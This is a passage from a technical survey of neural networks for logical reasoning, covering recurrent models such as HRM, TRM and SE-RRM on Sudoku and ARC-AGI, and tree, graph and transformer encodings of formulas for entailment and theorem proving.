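Together they give 9! × 6⁸ × 2 transformations, or about 1.2 trillion. Rotations and reflections are combinations of these, so the count already includes them. A thousand copies per puzzle use less than a billionth of the possibilities.

The person who writes the program that makes the copies has to know the rules of Sudoku. Swapping rows 1 and 2 is safe because both rows cross the same three boxes. Swapping rows 3 and 4 moves digits from one box to another and usually ruins the solution. A network trained only on the 1,000 solved puzzles has to learn this from the puzzles themselves.

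The transformed copies help by ruling out candidate rules, such as any that treats a 7 differently from a 3. They do not raise the number of examples in the Occam bound from 1,000 to a million, because the bound requires independent examples. The network still has to learn the constraints. The same transformations would be valid for a puzzle without boxes, where digits only have to be unique within each row and column, so only the solved boards show that the boxes matter.

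Experiments with other models suggest how much the copies contribute. The model card *sudoku dit extreme 1k* describes a small network that fills in masked cells. It memorised the 1,000 raw boards it was trained on and solved 0.1% of the test puzzles. The model in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), which keeps a list of candidate digits for each cell and can branch when it gets stuck, solved 31.6% without transformed copies in training or testing. These results don't establish how much accuracy TRM would lose without the copies.

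Even after training on a million boards, HRM had not learned that the digits are interchangeable. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) gave HRM each test puzzle and nine copies with the digits renamed, translated the answers back, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. If HRM had treated all digits alike, the ten answers would have matched and voting would have changed nothing. A network can instead have some symmetries built in. The one in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) does, and needs transformed copies only for renamed digits.

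The same approach works for logical formulas. In ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c), one can rename the variables or swap the two sides of ∧ or ∨. One can also replace a with ¬a throughout, as long as the value of a in the answer is flipped too. But swapping the sides of "if a then b" changes the meaning. If a solver is available, it can check a proposed transformation by solving a few hundred problems before and after the change.

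### What a few examples mean on ARC-AGI

HRM and TRM also became known for their scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark that tests whether a solver can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each task has a different rule, illustrated by two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must then apply the same change to another grid. With two attempts per grid, HRM scored 40.3% and TRM 44.6% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, they scored 5.0% and 7.8%.

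The network's training set includes the example pairs from the test tasks, each with an identifier for its task and for the transformation that produced the copy. At test time, the network receives only the new grid and the identifier, not the example pairs, so it must have learned the rule during training. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined one publicly released TRM network. It scored 40.0% with the correct identifiers and zero with blank or random ones.

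The zero is less damning than it sounds, because any solver would fail without the identifier. A grid by itself does not show which change to make. The network also did not see the answers to the test grids in training. But the result means that the network cannot take on a new task without further training, and most people would expect a system that learns a rule from a few examples to be able to do that. Sudoku does not have this problem, since the rules are the same for every puzzle.

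ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with the 41% claimed for the public ones. Replacing its two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, while keeping the rest of the procedure, lowered the score by at most about 5 points. The number of rounds mattered much more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from using more rounds in training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

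When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the example pairs from the 400 test tasks, leaving out 560 other tasks, HRM still scored 31%. Most of its performance therefore came from training on the tasks it was tested on. Transformed copies helped a lot, but 300 per task were nearly as good as 1,000, and 30 came within 4% of the best score. This suggests starting a new task with a few dozen copies per example.

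TRM's score depends on transformed copies at test time too. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that it fell from 40.0% to 29.25% when the network answered each puzzle once instead of voting over 1,000 transformed versions. Repeating the computation at test time raised the score only slightly, from 38.25% after the first step to 40.5% after the fourth. They studied only one network, so other versions of TRM may behave differently.

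### Learning to reason from 1,000 examples

A narrower form of the original claim holds up well on Sudoku. A small recurrent network can learn to solve most new puzzles of the same kind from 1,000 solved puzzles and transformed copies made by someone who knows which changes preserve a solution. The best results have improved since TRM. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) reached 97.9% with 7 million weights and the usual 1,000 puzzles and transformed copies.

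Some high scores on Sudoku-Extreme, however, come from training on more than 1,000 puzzles. Wang and colleagues' nearly perfect Sudoku results come from the full training set of about 3.8 million puzzles, although their summary mentions those results close to the figure of 1,000 training samples. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) uses 5,000 puzzles with 200 copies each, which gives the same million boards but five times as many independent examples.

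The largest controlled comparison also used more than a small dataset. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) trained models on the full Sudoku set, without shuffled copies. They report 98.41% for a recurrent model with 13.6 million weights and 18.3% for a transformer that answers in a single pass. The gap suggests that repeated computation still matters when data is plentiful, although the recurrent model also did about 96 times as much computation per answer. Their scores for older models are harder to interpret. The 87.4% they list for TRM matches its score with 1,000 puzzles, and their 50.0% for HRM is far below what Wang and colleagues reported for the full set.

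Ren and Liu raised doubts about whether these networks reason by testing HRM on completed boards with a single row or cell erased. HRM kept to the correct solution only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed to find the one missing digit. They attribute these failures to the training set, which contains only very hard puzzles, so a nearly finished board is unfamiliar. When they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in, the failures disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

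Ren and Liu also followed HRM's answers to individual puzzles from round to round. The error usually stayed at about the same level for many rounds, then either dropped suddenly to zero or never reached it. In the failures, HRM often settled on a wrong board that had few rule violations and that small changes would only have made worse. They concluded that HRM is guessing rather than reasoning. The sudden drops are weak evidence for this, because one correct deduction in a hard Sudoku can settle most of the remaining cells. The failures on puzzles with a single empty cell are stronger evidence, since anyone who knows the rules can fill that cell in.

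More attempts improve accuracy, as expected if the network is in effect guessing. Ren and Liu combined the easier copies, the renamed digits and votes from ten versions of HRM saved during training, and accuracy rose to 96.9%. Baek and colleagues added learned random variation to a model like TRM, which raised accuracy to 86.6% for a single attempt and 96.1% for a vote over 20 attempts. Since a program can check a completed Sudoku, a user could also skip the vote and keep the first answer that passes.

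Letting one attempt run longer is less reliable. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, raising the number of rounds from 16 to 320 improved TRM from 83.6% to 92.1%. But Li and colleagues found that a version of TRM with attention often lost correct solutions as it kept running. Among puzzles that it and their own model had both solved, it lost 19.7% of the solutions over the next 36 updates, while their model, which learns how much of each update to accept, lost none.

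A network can also score well on familiar problems without learning the general procedure. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained networks to fill in the missing operators in an arithmetic expression, given its result. Two versions differed only in how far back training propagated the error. On results up to 101, the range used in training, the first version scored 99.6% and the second 96.3%. On results from 102 to 201, the first scored 8.8% and the second 71.2%. Choosing the version with the higher in-distribution accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one that generalized much worse.

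TRM is also weak on problems with several correct answers, which include most of the formulas described earlier. Baek and colleagues tested it on placing queens on a board so that none attacks another. On 8×8 boards, where problems had 1.65 solutions on average, TRM gave a valid answer 66.8% of the time. On 10×10 boards, where they had 2.93, it did so 17.5% of the time. During training, the same question can appear with different solutions, and a network that always gives the same answer to the same question cannot match them all. Their model with random variation scored 99.5% on the 8×8 boards and 89.7% on the 10×10 boards with a single attempt.

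## Giving the network the syntax tree or graph of a formula

Transformed copies and repeated computation leave the form of the input unchanged. That matters little in Sudoku, where each cell has the same neighbours in every puzzle, but an operator's operands can be almost anywhere in a formula's string. The syntax tree is easy to compute, so it makes sense to try giving it to the network. The tree has helped a lot on entailment questions, especially with formulas longer than those in the training set. The early gains in theorem proving were also large, but transformers that read plain strings have since caught up with networks that work on graphs.

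### From the leaves up, or along the links

Take ¬a ∨ b, which is true unless Anna comes without Ben. In its tree, ∨ is at the top with ¬ and b below it, and a is below ¬. A tree network computes an embedding for each part, starting from the bottom:

1. It looks up the embeddings of a and b.
2. It puts the embedding of a through a small network for ¬, which outputs an embedding of ¬a.
3. It joins the embeddings of ¬a and b end to end and puts them through a small network for ∨, which outputs an embedding of the whole formula.

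Evans and colleagues tested two such networks. In the simpler one, TreeNet, each operator takes its joined inputs x and computes

h = W₁x + W₂σ(W₃x + d₃) + d₁

It then divides h by its length, which stops the numbers from growing from level to level. Each operator has its own weights, the W's and d's, and σ is a fixed curve that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. Every ∨ uses the same weights, so each ∨ in the training set helps train them. The network also doesn't have to work out which symbols each ∨ applies to.

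Tree networks are usually compared with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each symbol. The second tree network, TreeLSTM, has the same kind of memory but updates it along the branches of the tree. Adjustable gates control how much information each part of the formula passes up the tree.

A tree network has to fit everything about a subformula into one list of numbers, without information about the rest of the formula. Some information is unavoidably lost. Purgał, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2021) point out in *A Study of Continuous Vector Representations for Theorem Proving* that there are infinitely many formulas but only finitely many lists of a given length, because a computer stores each number to limited precision.

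A graph network treats the tree as a set of nodes joined by links, and information travels along the links in both directions. *Graph Representations for Higher-Order Logic and Theorem Proving* (Paliwal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical design. In each round, a small network computes a message for every link from the embeddings of its two nodes and a label that marks whether the lower node is the first or second part of the upper one. Each node averages the messages from above and, separately, those from below. Another small network combines the two averages with the node's current embedding, and the result is added to that embedding.

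In ¬a ∨ b, the ∨ node receives information about ¬ and b in the first round and about a in the second. Information about a takes three rounds to reach b because they are three links apart. After the last round, the network takes the largest value in each position across all the nodes to get one embedding for the formula. The embedding of ¬a depends on the formula around it, unlike in a tree network.

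### The same brackets as structure or as symbols

A fair test of whether the tree helps has to give tree networks and sequence networks the same information. Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015), in *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, did this with pairs of formulas built from six variables and the words "and", "or" and "not". The networks had to predict which of seven logical relations held between the two formulas, such as one-way entailment, equivalence or contradiction. Every formula was fully bracketed. The three tree networks used the brackets to build the tree, while the LSTM received them as symbols with their own embeddings. Each network embedded the two formulas separately, and a classifier of the same design then predicted the relation.

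They sorted the pairs by the number of operators in the more complex formula and made three training sets, with up to three operators (62,000 pairs), up to four (90,000) and up to six (160,000). The test pairs had up to 12.

Trained on 160,000 pairs, the tree networks reached 98.4% to 98.9% accuracy on the training data, and the LSTM reached 94.8%. On new pairs with four operators, the tree networks all exceeded 97%, and the LSTM again reached 94.8%. Always choosing the most common relation would have scored just over 50%.

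The gap was wider just past the training length. After training on formulas with up to four operators, the LSTM lost 10 points when test pairs went from four operators to five, while the next worst network lost 4.4. After training on up to six, it lost only 3 points from six to seven, and it handled longer formulas better than the best tree network trained on up to three. The larger training sets also contained longer formulas, so this improvement may not have come from having more examples.

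Bowman and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the amount of training data for the largest set. The LSTM was less accurate than the tree networks at every point but improved at about the same rate, so they thought more data was unlikely to change the result.

The tree may have helped partly by shortening the calculation. Bowman and colleagues treated operators as words, so a formula with six binary operators has 13 words and 12 pairs of brackets. The LSTM has to read all 37 symbols in sequence, while the tree network needs at most 12 steps to get from any word to the top of the tree. The LSTM was also less accurate on its own training data, which suggests that it had trouble with training or with the number of steps, and not only that too many rules fitted the examples.

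Shen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Ordered Memory*, returned to this task with a network that infers the tree from the string. It reads the string from left to right, keeps a stack of partly built subformulas, and learns when to merge them. They trained it and several other networks on about 135,000 pairs of formulas with up to six operators each, and tested them on longer ones. For a harder test, they removed from the training set every formula in which "and" or "or" came directly before a negation, then tested on longer formulas with that pattern.

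| Network | Tree supplied | 7 operators | 12 operators | Longer formulas with the removed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeRNN | yes | 98% | 96% | 86% |
| TreeLSTM | yes | 94% | 86% | 76% |
| Ordered Memory | no | 98% | 92% | 81% |
| LSTM | no | 88% | 69% | 59% |
| Transformer | no | 51% | 48% | 51% |

The transformer had learned only how common each relation was, and Shen and colleagues could not get it to train properly. Ordered Memory performed almost as well as the networks that were given the tree. The trees it built sometimes differed from the true ones, but in harmless ways, such as grouping several "and"s in a row differently. A network can therefore work without being given the tree if it is designed to infer one.

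The method of merging two subformulas mattered much more when the network was not given the tree. When Shen and colleagues replaced Ordered Memory's merging component with the simpler one from TreeRNN, accuracy fell to 69% at seven operators and 53% at 12. The same simple component gave the best results at these lengths when the tree was supplied.

### 100,000 entailment questions

The yes-or-no entailment questions that Evans and colleagues built are harder to answer with shortcuts. They chose formulas in groups of four, so that each formula appears in one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. For example, a entails a ∨ b, and ¬a ∧ ¬b entails ¬b. Swapping the second formulas makes both answers no, since a does not entail ¬b, and ¬a ∧ ¬b does not entail a ∨ b. A network that looks at only one of the two formulas in each question can therefore do no better than guessing.

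The training set has 100,000 questions, with one to ten operators per formula. The easy test set was generated the same way. Formulas in the hard test set have 15 to 20 operators. Those in the largest test set have 20 to 30 operators and 20 to 26 variables. Guessing would score 50% on all three test sets.

| Network | Form of input | Easy | Hard | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeLSTM | tree | 77.8% | 74.2% | 59.3% |
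| TreeNet | tree | 72.2% | 69.7% | 56.6% |
| LSTM | string | 68.3% | 58.1% | 52.7% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | string | 65.8% | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| Convolutional network | string | 59.7% | 52.6% | 50.4% |
| Transformer | string | 56.8% | 50.8% | 50.3% |

The convolutional network detects patterns among neighbouring symbols, which works well for images but badly here, because an operator and its operands may be far apart. The transformer's score with this training set is little evidence about transformers in general, since those trained on written-out solution steps did far better on a related task.

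As in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the tree helped most with longer formulas. TreeLSTM scored 3.6 points lower on the hard set than on the easy one, while the LSTM scored 10.2 points lower. But TreeLSTM still got more than a fifth of the easy questions wrong and did little better than guessing on the largest formulas. The tree shows which parts of a formula belong together, but the network still has to learn how to decide entailment from them. PossibleWorldNet, a tree network that Evans and colleagues designed around the definition of entailment, scored above 96% on both the easy and hard sets.

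They also tried renaming the variables at random each time a training question appeared. The weaker networks that read strings gained 2 to 3 points from this, while the tree networks gained 7 to 15. Subtracting 7 to 15 points from TreeLSTM's score on the easy set gives 63% to 71%, which is about where the LSTM finished. Without renaming, the tree might have brought little advantage on questions of familiar length. A likely explanation is that once the grouping is no longer a problem, the arbitrary names are the main remaining obstacle. Renaming is therefore worth doing when training a network on trees, and it takes almost no extra effort.

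### Tree positions for transformers

A transformer's attention mechanism treats the input as an unordered collection unless the input includes each symbol's position. The usual solution is to add numbers to each symbol's embedding that encode its place in the sequence. Shiv and Quirk (2019), in *Novel positional encodings to enable tree-based transformers*, instead encoded the symbol's place in the tree.

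The code records the path from the top. Each step down adds 10 on the left for a first part or 01 for a second part, and the same number of digits drops off on the right. With room for two steps, the symbols of ¬a ∧ (b ∨ c) get these codes:

| Symbol | Path from the top | Code |
|---|---|---|
| ∧ | none | 00 00 |
| ¬ | first | 10 00 |
| ∨ | second | 01 00 |
| a | first, then first | 10 10 |
| b | second, then first | 10 01 |
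| c | second, then second | 01 01 |

Going back up from b means deleting its first two digits and adding two zeros at the end, which gives 01 00, the code for ∨. Every step up or down is a linear operation, so it can be done by multiplying the code by a fixed table of numbers and adding a fixed list. Attention can learn such operations easily, so it can learn relations like "the other part of the same operator". Ordinary position codes make relations like "three symbols to the left" linear too, but these rarely mean anything in a formula.

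The code holds a limited number of steps, which Shiv and Quirk set at 32. For symbols deeper than that, it omits the first steps from the top. The full version also gives less weight to steps nearer the top, by an amount that the network learns.

Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, tested these codes on finding satisfying assignments. They trained transformers on 800,000 formulas of up to 35 symbols. Both kinds of position code worked equally well on formulas of familiar length, but on formulas of 35 to 50 symbols, the transformer gave a correct assignment for 86.1% with tree positions and 75.7% with ordinary ones. Langedijk and colleagues found a similar gain from tree positions, from 66.2% to 77.4%, after correcting the lopsided trees in the original data. These scores can't be used to judge whether transformers beat the tree networks above,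 because most of these formulas have many correct answers, while entailment questions have only one.

The gain on longer formulas makes sense. A transformer trained only on formulas of up to 35 symbols has not been trained on the ordinary positional encoding for position 45, but a symbol in a longer formula may well have a tree path that appeared in training, or one made of steps that did.

Changing the kind of formula reduced accuracy far more than changing its length. Hahn and colleagues worked mainly with temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to propositional logic. A transformer trained on random temporal formulas solved 24.7% of formulas built from patterns common in engineering, and one trained on the pattern-based formulas solved 38.5% of the random ones.

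### Drawing a formula as a graph

A formula has one syntax tree, but there are several ways to turn that tree into a graph. For (¬a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ c), one can keep the plain tree with its nine nodes or merge the two copies of ¬a, which leaves seven:

```
    plain tree            shared subformulas

        ∨                     ∨
      /   \                 /   \
     ∧     ∧               ∧     ∧
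    / \   / \             / \   / \
   ¬   b ¬   c           b   \ /   c
   |     |                    ¬
   a     a                    |
                              a
```

Labels on the links preserve the order of the parts. A third way is to merge only equal leaves, so that the two a's become one node but the two ¬'s stay separate.

Paliwal and colleagues compared such graphs in theorem proving. Their network works with HOL Light, a program in which people build computer-checked proofs. At each step, the network chooses one of 41 standard proof moves and ranks earlier theorems by how useful they are likely to be. It learned from about 375,000 steps in human proofs of 10,200 theorems. They measured the share of 3,225 other theorems that it could prove.

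The best graph network proved 49.95% of them. An earlier network that read the formulas as strings had proved 32.65%, but it differed in other ways too. A simple network that ignored the order of the symbols proved 37.98%, so the string network had evidently made poor use of the order. The cleanest baseline is the graph network itself with no rounds of messages, since it has the same nodes but makes no use of the links:

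| Graph | No rounds | 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared subformulas | 40.9% | 50.0% |
| Shared subformulas, messages only downwards | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Plain tree | 40.2% | 45.7% |
| Shared subformulas plus random links | 41.2% | 42.9% |
| Shared subformulas, messages only upwards | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Shared subformulas, variable names hidden | 31.8% | 37.4% |
| Shared leaves only | 41.8% | 30.5% |

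With shared subformulas, the links added 9 points. With shared leaves, the network did worse with the links than without them. Paliwal and colleagues do not explain this difference, which would have been hard to predict because sharing subformulas merges the same leaves as well as larger subformulas. A graph that seems reasonable can evidently be worse than none, so at least two are worth testing.

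Links might help just by letting information spread through the formula, whatever they connect. To test this, Paliwal and colleagues linked each node to three random others, labeling these links to distinguish them from the real ones. This raised the score from 42.9% to 43.7% with two rounds of messages, but lowered it by 7 points with 12 rounds. Better spreading of information therefore explains little of the gain from the real links.

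However, they left the real links in place, so they didn't test a network with random links alone. For a new task, a stricter control is to keep the same number of links but shuffle which nodes they connect. If the network does as well with shuffled links as with real ones, it is not using the structure of the formula.

Passing messages only downwards, from an operator to its parts, worked almost as well as passing them in both directions, while passing them only upwards added about 1 point. This is surprising because tree networks pass information only upwards. For choosing a useful theorem, where an expression occurs may matter more than what it is made of. This result is not a reason to avoid tree networks for entailment, where the truth of a formula depends on the truth of its parts.

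Hiding the variable names lowered the score by over 12 points, although it doesn't change what a theorem means. Mathematicians choose names by convention, so a name is often a clue to the kind of object it stands for. In Evans and colleagues' data, the names were arbitrary and gave no such clue, and training the network to ignore them helped.

Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Graph Neural Network Representations of Logical Formulae with Subgraph Pooling*, addressed a different weakness, which is that forming a single embedding from the largest values across all nodes discards the formula's structure. They instead combined the nodes along the links, from the leaves to the top, as a tree network does. They also made the embedding of a candidate theorem depend on matching symbols in the statement to be proved.

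On Mizar, a library of formal mathematics, they trained networks on 417,763 examples to judge whether a theorem would be useful in a given proof. A graph network with the usual final step scored 76.9%. Combining along the links raised this to 77.4%, and comparing the two formulas raised it to 79.7%, so most of the improvement came from letting the two formulas influence each other. The best version scored 81.0%. When it chose the theorems, the automatic prover E solved 1,484 of 3,252 problems, compared with 918 when E received every available theorem and the same 90 seconds. This shows that choosing theorems well helps, but not that doing so requires a graph.

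On a second dataset, Holstep, the network had to judge whether a step belonged to the proof of a given theorem. Crouse and colleagues reported a score of 91.4%, compared with 83.0% for an earlier string network. They also noted that a previous graph network had scored 90.3% with the theorem as input and 90.0% without it. The steps themselves evidently contain clues, so a high score on Holstep is weak evidence of reasoning about the theorem.

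### Graphs against transformers and language models

Most of these comparisons set graphs against string networks that are now dated. Lamont, Norrish and colleagues (2024), in *BAIT*, compared graph networks with transformers on several theorem-proving datasets. They made the graphs and the strings from the same fully bracketed text, so both kinds of network received the same information, as in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. They also tested structure-aware transformers, in which every layer passes messages along the graph before applying attention. The table gives the better of two versions of these:

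| Task | Symbols without order | Graph network | Transformer | Structure-aware transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a proof move (HOList) | 32.1% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 39.1% |
| Choosing theorems (Mizar) | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| Choosing theorems (LeanStep) | 92.1% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 97.0% |
| Judging proof steps (Holstep) | 75.7% | 90.3% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Choosing theorems (HOL4) | 87.4% | 91.6% | 91.8% | 91.1% |

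The transformer beat the graph network on four of these five tasks, though usually by only 0.2 points. Adding the graph to a transformer improved results by 0.4 to 1.4 points on the first four tasks. These differences are small compared with TreeLSTM's lead of roughly 7 to 16 points over the LSTM on entailment.

The exception is HOL4, the smallest dataset, with only 7,000 different expressions. The structure-aware transformer did worse there than every network except the one that ignores order, although it should have had its biggest lead there if structure helped most when data is scarce. Lamont and colleagues suspect that it was too complex for so little data. The plain graph network did not beat the transformer there either. This is only one dataset, but it is a reason to be cautious about adding structure through a larger and more complicated network.

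They also tested both kinds of network in TacticZero, a system that learns to prove theorems by trial and error. After training on 948 theorems, it proved 64.6% of 237 new ones with the graph network and 63.3% with the transformer, a difference of three theorems. It had proved 43.0% with its original string network. That network had been trained only to reproduce its input, whereas the other two had first been trained to choose useful theorems. This earlier training may therefore have mattered more than the form of the input.

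Pre-trained language models have further weakened the case for graphs. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) describes a tool that finds useful theorems for proofs in Lean. A transformer turns the text of the current goal and of every available theorem into embeddings, and the tool picks the theorems whose embeddings are closest in direction to the goal's. The tool uses no graph, and the paper calls this kind of text-based search the standard method.

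*Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean* (2025) adds a graph network to a language model's embeddings. The combination was better at finding useful theorems than text alone. But when the researchers tested the parts separately, the results suggested that the gain might come from differences in training rather than from the graph, so it is unclear whether a graph adds anything once a pre-trained model has processed the text. The entailment experiments are more relevant to a small network trained from scratch on a new notation, although even those used at least 62,000 examples.

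### What the structure costs

Tree networks train more slowly than LSTMs. An LSTM does the same sequence of calculations for every formula of a given length, so a graphics processor can handle many formulas at once. This is harder with trees because their shapes differ. The slowdown hardly matters with a thousand short formulas, but it can make a method impractical on large datasets. One version of Lamont and colleagues' structure-aware transformer needs a list of all the nodes above and below each node, and producing these lists for Holstep took too much computation.

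Graph networks need enough rounds to carry information between distant parts of a formula, and each round takes time and memory. Paliwal and colleagues had to train on fewer examples at a time when they used plain trees with eight or more rounds. Even 12 rounds were too few to carry information from every leaf to the top of their largest formulas. Sharing repeated subformulas made the graphs much smaller. For example, the graph of "for all x, x = x", with a node for every piece of type information, shrank from 27 nodes to 15.

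All these methods also need a correct parse, which is an analysis of how the parts of the input fit together. A parser may group the words of an English problem incorrectly, and a tree network then combines the wrong parts, without any brackets or word order it could use to correct the error.

Another approach uses the tree only during training. Purgał and colleagues trained networks to read a formula as a string and produce an embedding from which two other networks could recover the tree. One of these names the operator at the top, and the other produces embeddings of its parts. The same two networks can then repeat the process on each part. The network that reads the string has to learn how the formula is grouped for this to work, but once trained it works without a parser or a graph.

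## Building symmetries and constraints into the model

A syntax tree describes one formula, so a program has to produce a new one for each problem. Other knowledge holds for all problems of a kind, and a designer can build it into the model once. In Sudoku, for example, the nine digits are interchangeable, each cell constrains only 20 others, and every rule can be written as a ban on two cells holding the same digit. A model with more of this knowledge built in needs fewer training puzzles, but it has less left to learn, so a high score after training on ten puzzles may reflect what the designer built in more than what the network learned.

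### Interchangeable digits

Training on transformed copies did not teach HRM to treat all digits alike. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) introduces SE-RRM, a recurrent reasoning model designed so that it must treat them alike. Under this property, called equivariance, renaming the digits in the puzzle renames them in the answer and changes nothing else.

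HRM and TRM have a separate embedding for each digit. SE-RRM uses one shared embedding, d, which means only "this digit is here". It keeps a list of numbers for every combination of a cell and a symbol, starting with d where the cell holds that digit and zeros where it doesn't. Blanks are not interchangeable with digits, so they get their own embedding, s. If the top row of a 4×4 Sudoku is 1, blank, blank, 4, its part of the input looks like this:

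| Symbol | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | d |
| blank | 0 | s | s | 0 |

The full input has 16 columns. If someone swaps 1 and 4 throughout the puzzle, the lines for 1 and 4 trade places and everything else stays the same. Each layer of the network then does three things:

1. Attention along positions lets the 16 cells exchange information within each line. The line for 1 can register that the top row already has a 1.
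2. Attention along symbols lets the five entries for each cell exchange information. If 1, 2 and 4 are impossible in a cell, 3 must go there.
3. A small network updates each entry separately.

All three steps use the same weights for every line and ignore the order of the lines, so the lines for 1 and 4 stay swapped throughout. The network then gives each entry a score, and the digit with the highest score fills the cell. Wherever the network put a 1 in the original puzzle, it now puts a 4. This holds for any weights, even untrained ones. It doesn't make the answers correct, since a bad network makes the same mistakes in both versions.

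Freinschlag and colleagues trained SE-RRM on the usual 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with 1,000 copies of each, then tested it on other grid sizes without further training:

| Grid | HRM, puzzles solved | TRM, puzzles solved | SE-RRM, puzzles solved | SE-RRM, blank cells correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0% | 0% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| 9×9 | 63.5% | 71.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| 16×16 | cannot run | cannot run | 0% | 52.0% |
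| 25×25 | cannot run | cannot run | 0% | 31.5% |

SE-RRM has 2 million weights, fewer than either of the other models. The TRM in this comparison is the version that uses attention. The version with fixed connections, which scored 87.4% in the TRM paper, works on only one grid size.

HRM and TRM cannot run on the larger grids because they have no embeddings for 10 and above, whereas SE-RRM can add lines for them. SE-RRM fills in far more cells correctly than guessing would, but it solves none of the larger puzzles, so accepting new symbols is evidently much easier than solving bigger problems. Its success on 4×4 grids is less surprising because the box rule matters much less on a small grid. Digit symmetry does not help with the change from 3×3 to 2×2 boxes, but half of all 4×4 grids that satisfy the row and column rules also satisfy the box rule, compared with about one in 830,000 for 9×9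 grids.

The claim that SE-RRM needs fewer transformed copies is based on its ARC-AGI results, where colours play the role of Sudoku's digits. With eight rotations and reflections per puzzle, it scored 45.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.1% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM with roughly 1,000 copies. Some of that reduction was possible without SE-RRM, since ARC Prize found that HRM did nearly as well with 30 copies per task. On Sudoku, SE-RRM trained on 1,000 copies per puzzle, so its score there doesn't show that it would work as well with fewer.

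Maze symbols are not interchangeable, since a wall and the goal have different roles, so Freinschlag and colleagues gave each symbol its own embedding. The network still solved 88.8% of the mazes, compared with 85.3% for TRM. Because it led here without symbol symmetry, its extra attention layer or larger internal state may also account for some of its lead on Sudoku. For ARC-AGI, they used a weaker form of symmetry in which all colours start out alike, but training can separate them in tasks where a colour such as red has a special role.

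The extra dimension also requires more computation. For a 9×9 grid with ten symbols, attention compares about 11 times as many pairs. In a logical formula, the variables are interchangeable but ∧ and ∨ are not, so a similar network would need a separate embedding for each operator, like the one the grid network uses for blanks.

### Rotations and reflections

Rotating or reflecting a Sudoku also preserves its solution, which turns or flips with the board. *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large models' answers follow this symmetry. A diffusion language model starts with gaps in a text and can fill them in any order. The models had to fill in cells on partly completed boards where the visible digits already determined the answer.

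On Sudoku boards with 16 empty cells, LLaDA-8B was right 49.7% of the time, averaged over the eight rotations and reflections of each board. It solved 97.7% of the boards in at least one orientation but only 1.8% in all eight. Random variation between attempts does not explain this gap. Hong and colleagues compared one attempt at each orientation with eight attempts at the original board. Across the models and settings they tried on Sudoku, the gap between "right at least once" and "right every time" was 21.8 to 81.5 percentage points wider when the orientation changed. These failures don't show up in average accuracy, so measuring the share of problems that a network solves in every equivalent form is also useful.

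They also proved that a common way of describing positions is badly suited to this symmetry. Suppose a network numbers the cells from 0 to 80 in reading order, and its attention depends only on the contents of two cells and the difference between their numbers. The cell to the right has a number 1 higher, and the cell below has a number 9 higher. A rotation turns one into the other, so a symmetric attention mechanism has to treat differences of 1 and 9 alike. But a difference of 1 also separates the end of one row from the start of the next, on the other side of the board, so the mechanism has to treat those two cells like neighbours.

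Together, these ties leave only three groups among the 161 possible differences: zero, the other even numbers, and the odd numbers. The mechanism then cannot distinguish the next cell in the row from an unrelated cell 41 places later. The theorem covers only a single attention component, and other parts of a network could make up for the loss. Still, it shows that forcing a symmetry onto an unsuitable description can remove information the task depends on.

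Hong and colleagues therefore tried to teach the symmetry through training. After ordinary fine-tuning on Sudoku, LLaDA-8B solved 47.7% of the test boards in all eight orientations. Adding random rotations and reflections gave 46.0%, so transformed copies alone did not help. Training instead on the partly filled boards from a step-by-step solving procedure gave 74.8%, and combining the two gave 86.1%. The last two methods rely on the designer to supply a procedure that can already solve the puzzles.

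### Telling the network which cells are related

Representing the puzzle as a graph of cells avoids the problem with reading order. Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017), in *Recurrent Relational Networks*, linked each Sudoku cell to the eight others in its row, the eight others in its column and the four remaining cells in its box. Each cell has 20 links, so the graph has 81 × 20 / 2 = 810 links, one for each pair of cells that may not share a digit. The graph specifies where the rules apply, but the network still has to learn that linked cells must hold different digits and how to use this to solve a puzzle.

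At each step, every cell i sends a message to each linked cell j, and j adds up its messages and updates its state h:

mᵢⱼ = f(hᵢ, hⱼ)

hⱼ ← g(hⱼ, xⱼ, Σᵢ mᵢⱼ)

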